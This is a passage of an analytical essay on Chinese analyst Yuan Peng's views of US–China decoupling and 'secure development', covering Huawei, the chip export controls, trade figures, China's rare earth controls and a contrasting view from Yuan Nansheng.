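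*「去中國化」和中國的應對* ("'De-Sinicization' and China's Response"), a 2020 essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, is closer to Yuan's position. It argues that trade decoupling is unlikely because China is so deeply embedded in global production, but that a new type of cold war has already begun in technology, geopolitics and ideology. Yuan accepts most of this distinction between trade and the other areas but rejects the idea of a new Cold War.

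Yuan Nansheng, the former consul general, was less willing than Yuan Peng to rule out decoupling. Lo reports in *US-China relations* that he also rejected Yuan Peng's starting point, calling it a misjudgment to believe that American power was waning. If the United States remains strong, it can withstand cutting more ties, so the two men's different views of American power may explain part of their disagreement.

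Hoyle found an even wider range of views in Chinese journals, from scholars who thought full decoupling was almost impossible to others who saw a long-term trend towards it. Those who wrote later tended to be more pessimistic. In 2017 two economists put the chance of a large trade war during Trump's first term at under 5 percent, but such a war began the next year.

### Huawei, chips and trade since 2020

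Huawei's revenue fell from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021, after it lost TSMC as a supplier and sold Honor. By 2024 it had recovered to 862 billion. In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. SMIC had no EUV machines, so it used older ones and exposed the same layer of a chip several times, which costs more and produces more faulty chips. Xu reports that ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, warned in January 2023 that pressure would make the Chinese "double their efforts".

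Despite the recovery, China still depends on foreign chip technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of US export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The research firm TechInsights took apart samples of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip at the time, and found processor parts from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine but had not yet made working chips with it. China's total chip imports also grew, from just over $300 billion in 2018, by Segal's figure, to about $385 billion in 2024, although China re-exports many of those chips inside finished electronics.

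Beijing has done some of the decoupling itself. Yuan leaves this out and describes decoupling as an American project, as Hoyle found most Chinese scholars did. Segal points out that both governments had been trying to reduce their dependence, China through Made in China 2025 and heavy investment in semiconductors and AI. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 just after Washington had agreed to allow its sale. If an American government wanted to restore the old technology trade, China would now be reluctant to buy.

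Trade as a whole followed a different path from chips. US–China goods trade rose from about $560 billion in 2020 to a record of about $690 billion in 2022, even as the technology controls tightened. It then fell from about $580 billion in 2024 to $415 billion in 2025, mainly because of tariffs. This fits poorly with the selective reading of Yuan's forecast, since the largest recent break came in ordinary goods that have little to do with security. Both governments' retreat from the highest tariffs fits his argument about shared interests better, and Garcia reports that the May 2026 summit reopened agricultural trade.

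China's exports to the United States fell by about a fifth in 2025, but its exports to the world rose by about 5 percent. Some of those exports reached American buyers through factories in countries such as Vietnam that assemble products from Chinese parts. Even the reduced direct trade is far larger than American trade with the Soviet Union was during the Cold War. That trade was worth less than $5 billion in 1979, one of its best years.

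## What he recommends for China

Since Yuan expects Washington to keep its restrictions whatever China does, most of his advice concerns China itself. In the last part of the May 2020 essay, he writes that the key question is whether China can manage its own affairs well. He considers this the precondition for a fresh start with the outside world and the basis of "national rejuvenation", the Party's term for restoring China's strength and standing. He suggests neither retaliation nor any concession that might persuade the United States to relax its controls.

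### Reform, a pause and unified opinion

Yuan wants China to continue reform and opening, the programme of market reform and foreign trade that Deng Xiaoping began in 1978. He also recommends a short pause to rest and learn lessons between the Party's goal for its own centenary in 2021 and its more ambitious goal for the centenary of the People's Republic in 2049. This is his least conventional suggestion, though he does not say which mistakes he has in mind.

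He also wants to settle the quarrels on Chinese social media. He introduces this with Deng's slogan about freeing the mind and seeking truth from facts, but then calls for correction and guidance, because he thinks the next stage will be extremely hard without unified thinking. This fits badly with the pause, since a country that wants to learn from its mistakes needs people who are willing to point them out.

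### Secure development

Yuan's main change to earlier policy is to qualify Deng's maxim that "development is the hard truth". Deng used it in 1992 against conservatives who feared that market reform would undermine socialism, and it meant that growth came first. Yuan accepts the maxim but says that after 40 years of reform it needs a prefix, and that only "secure development" is the real hard truth.

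He gives two reasons. At home, an unexpected disaster could wipe out decades of economic gains overnight. Abroad, rivals might strike China when it is halfway across the river. The image is from Sunzi's *Art of War*, which advises a general to attack once half of the enemy's army has crossed, because the army can then neither form up nor easily retreat. Yuan describes China as moving from a large country to a strong one, so it is rich enough to alarm its rivals but still depends on them for things it cannot make.

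Yuan's example is biosecurity, which the pandemic had exposed as a weakness. He does not apply the image to technology, though it would fit Huawei's dependence on TSMC well. A phone maker following Deng's maxim would buy the best chip it could afford, but one following Yuan's would also consider what happens if the supplier stops selling, and might reasonably choose a worse chip from a Chinese factory. Yuan does not say how much growth China should give up for this protection.

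Xi had already paired development with security in 2014, when he presented the overall national security concept. An official history of the slogan by the Marxism Research Network dates the start of its fourth stage to September 2020. In October 2020, five months after Yuan's essay, a Party plenum called for "more secure development". The wording is similar to Yuan's, probably because both drew on the existing doctrine, and no source shows that he influenced the plenum.

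### Neighbours, trade and struggle

Yuan's foreign policy advice is more conventional. He wants China to deepen the Belt and Road, beginning in the Asia-Pacific, and to improve ties with its neighbours. In the third part of the essay he presents this as a forecast of how China will respond to American "small circles", but later he treats it as a task. He also says China should keep defending free trade and multilateralism, and should strengthen global governance while Western countries neglect it. In *The International Environment and China's Role amid Great Changes*, Dai gives similar advice about developing countries and global institutions.

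More trading partners would make China harder to isolate, but they would do little to ease its shortage of advanced chips. Customers in Indonesia or Kazakhstan cannot replace the American, Japanese and Dutch makers of chip machinery.

In the October 2021 interview that CCAS summarises, Yuan ranks China's rejuvenation above its relations with the United States, which he calls a "small situation" within the "overall situation" of rejuvenation. This means that Beijing should not change its priorities in response to each new American measure. He thinks China still has a long period of opportunity ahead but has reached the riskiest stage, so it should stay calm. He seems to cite Confucius' advice to repay kindness with kindness and injury with justice, though the rough translation makes this hard to confirm. He says that rising powers have often gone to war and that China is determined not to,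 but that "struggle is indispensable".

Yuan gives struggle even more weight in *Fundamentals to Observe for Maintaining and Shaping National Security*, a 2022 article written to promote an official study guide to Xi's doctrine. He calls it the essential feature of national security work. In the translation that CSIS published, he describes secure development as a "dynamic balance" between high-quality development and high-level security, and he credits the October 2020 plenum with putting the two together in the five-year plan. The article does not include the call for a pause. It repeats Party language at length, so it is weaker evidence of his own judgment than the 2020 essay.

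### What the advice leaves out

None of these texts contains a plan for chips, a list of countermeasures, a budget or a timetable. The phrase "technological self-reliance", which soon became common in Chinese policy, does not appear in the 2020 essay or the 2022 article. Yuan may have been more specific in private, since CICIR writes internal reports for the leadership. But secrecy does not fully explain the omission, because other Chinese writers have discussed such details openly.

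One of them was Wang, his colleague at CICIR. In February 2021 Wang wrote that China's policy toward the United States had been mainly defensive, mixing retaliation with efforts to keep the two economies tied together. He thought this had worked against Trump, but that a longer contest required a long-term strategy capable of offence and defence. He named four weak points (technology, finance, computer networks and biology) and said the risk of an American "stranglehold" had shown how urgent self-reliance was. He also listed China's assets, including its huge domestic market, which he thought would attract foreign resources. He still gave no plan for building chips, but readers could at least tell from his article where to start.

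Engineers and economists have gone further. Lu (2023), a specialist in high-performance computing, calls self-reliance a protracted war and says China is short of key components partly because its manufacturers avoid domestic parts whenever they can, so domestic suppliers never get the orders that would help them improve. In *中美科技博弈背景下我国现代化产业体系建设* ("Building China's Modern Industrial System amid US–China Technology Rivalry"), Cai Hongbo and Zhang Jiaojiao (2026) recommend state-led mobilisation, closer links between research and industry, more openness in setting standards, and education reform.

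In *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook* (2024), Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for greater technological self-reliance and better tools against sanctions. Chen is Yuan's superior if the 2023 report about Yuan's new post is correct. This is the closest thing to an answer from Yuan's side of government, but it is the ministry's position, and nothing shows that Yuan wrote it.

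### What China did

Xi had settled on a more concrete approach before Yuan's essay appeared. In an April 2020 speech, which the Party published only that autumn, he said China should build supply chains it could control and make foreign production depend more on China, so that it could deter other countries from cutting it off. China's later policy is therefore very unlikely to have come from Yuan's published advice.

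Beijing has replaced foreign chip technology where it can. The plan for electronics manufacturing in 2026–30 puts "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits" first, according to People's Daily's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026). Analysts quoted there describe a change from fixing separate gaps to rebuilding the whole industry. Liu (2026), in *Xi Jinping has made China's hard-tech rise core to his policy*, argues that American pressure helped turn China from a "fast follower" into a country at the technological frontier. But China is still vulnerable to American controls. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, quotes Chinese analysts who think tighter controls could limit China's access to advanced computing to some extent. They add that Chinese demand for cheap AI services could speed up the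 move to domestic chips. The article also cites a forecast that the gap between leading American and Chinese AI models could widen through 2027.

Beijing also built up its own export controls. In a 2026 report funded by the Dutch foreign ministry, Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues treat the 2020 Export Control Law as the turning point. China's earlier rules mostly dealt with weapons proliferation, while the new system is meant mainly to deter and coerce in economic conflicts, with some benefits for Chinese industry.

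Since April 2025, for example, China has required exporters to get a licence for each sale of seven rare earths, including two used in the strong magnets in electric cars and missiles. In October 2025 it added five more and extended its controls to goods that foreign factories make with Chinese rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). That extension resembles the American foreign direct product rule. China suspended the October measures after its truce with Trump and has renewed the suspension until 10 January 2027 while it negotiates a broader trade deal, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). The April licensing requirement remains in force. Beijing has also suspended its wider minerals ban until 27 January, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension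 of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), but it still bans sales to the American military of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

These measures fit Yuan's call for struggle at critical moments but are hard to reconcile with his defence of free trade. *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (Lin, 2026) reports that when Washington issued its new chip rule in November 2026, China's foreign ministry called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction". China's own rule on foreign-made goods could be criticised on the same grounds.

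### Openness and security together

Yuan wants both openness and security and does not say which should take priority when they conflict. In the 2020 essay he quotes Zheng Bijian, the Party theorist behind the phrase "peaceful rise", on China developing independently while remaining linked to the world economy. In its 2025 white paper on national security, the government goes further and claims that openness and security reinforce each other.

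Openness can sometimes make China more secure. Foreign companies with factories in China have a reason to lobby against decoupling, and a wide choice of suppliers offers some protection. China has also kept opening in some areas. It removed its last limits on foreign ownership in manufacturing in November 2024, and it now lets citizens of dozens of countries enter without a visa. It is least open where it fears dependence, as in chips, or sees a threat to the state, as with data.

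Foreign businesses noticed the second tendency in 2023, when Chinese authorities raided the American due diligence firm Mintz and the consultancy Capvision, and a revised counter-espionage law widened the range of information that could count as secret. By China's own count, foreign investment fell by 27 percent in 2024. The slow economy and American restrictions also deterred investors, so it is hard to say how much of the fall came from security policy. But companies have a good reason to invest elsewhere if they cannot safely check a Chinese partner's accounts.

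The harm to growth is clearest in China's pandemic policy. Yuan's 2022 article approvingly quotes the study guide's call for "total war" against Covid-19. Shanghai was locked down that spring, and China's economy grew by only 3 percent in 2022, against a target of about 5.5 percent, though a property slump also contributed. On technology, Hu Guangzhou, an economist at the China Europe International Business School, points out that Chinese firms learned from leading Western firms through trade and investment, and that losing these channels makes innovation harder and more expensive. He blames Western "de-risking" for this loss, but China's own security rules can also damage those channels.

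Beijing still pursues growth alongside security. In a study for the Japan Institute of International Affairs, Tsuchiya Takahiro found that Xi's report to the 2022 Party Congress used "security" and "struggle" more often than earlier reports, and "reform" and "opening" less often. He reads this as an attempt to combine security with development. Chen's *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* (2026) lists coordinating the two among the principles of the new five-year plan.

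Some Chinese researchers are now trying to estimate what security measures cost, which Yuan never did. Trivium China's *Rethinking technology export controls* (2026) describes a proposal from four state-affiliated institutes for deciding which industrial technologies China should stop selling. China would restrict a technology only if it led in that technology, buyers had no substitute, and the restriction cost China no more than it cost its rivals. The researchers identified 63 technologies in which China leads or is competing for the lead, but they lacked the time and data to check for substitutes or estimate the costs.

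Those drawbacks include a loss of foreign trust. Qiao-Franco and colleagues advise European governments to find other sources of critical minerals and to prepare their own retaliation. If those governments do so, China will be less able to deter them. A threat to withhold rare earths is most useful while customers still expect China to supply them normally.

### Yuan Nansheng's warning

In September 2020 the former diplomat Yuan Nansheng published advice that reads in places like a reply to Yuan Peng, although it does not appear to name him. According to CCAS, Yuan Nansheng called it a "strategic misjudgement" to treat the pandemic as a historic opportunity for China's rise. He said the United States still had the best technology, the largest consumer market and the world's main currency, and might be the first to recover. He also warned that unchecked nationalism would look to other countries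 like a "China First" policy. He recommended Deng's advice to hide one's strength and bide one's time, and compared good diplomacy to a sheathed sword that everyone knows is there.

The warning about nationalism is a weak criticism of Yuan Peng. He wanted China to stay calm and rest before its next effort, and he wrote that its favourable position was not yet a strategic advantage. His later emphasis on struggle is further from Yuan Nansheng's view, but he still rejected war.

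The warning about American decline is more damaging. In his June 2020 interview, Yuan said the United States had put off necessary reforms since the Cold War and that its prosperity might soon end. Instead, the American economy recovered quickly. China's output fell relative to America's, from about three-quarters in 2021 to under two-thirds in 2024 at market exchange rates, partly because the dollar rose and Chinese prices stagnated.

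Yet the case for secure development does not depend on American decline. If the United States remains strong, it can cut off supplies for longer, which gives China more reason to protect itself. The mistake of predicting decline matters more for timing, because a government that expects its rival to weaken may think it can wait.

Yuan Nansheng's advice has also had mixed results. In 2025 China restricted rare earth exports, and Washington made concessions on tariffs. But the restrictions also gave every country that buys these metals a reason to look for another supplier.
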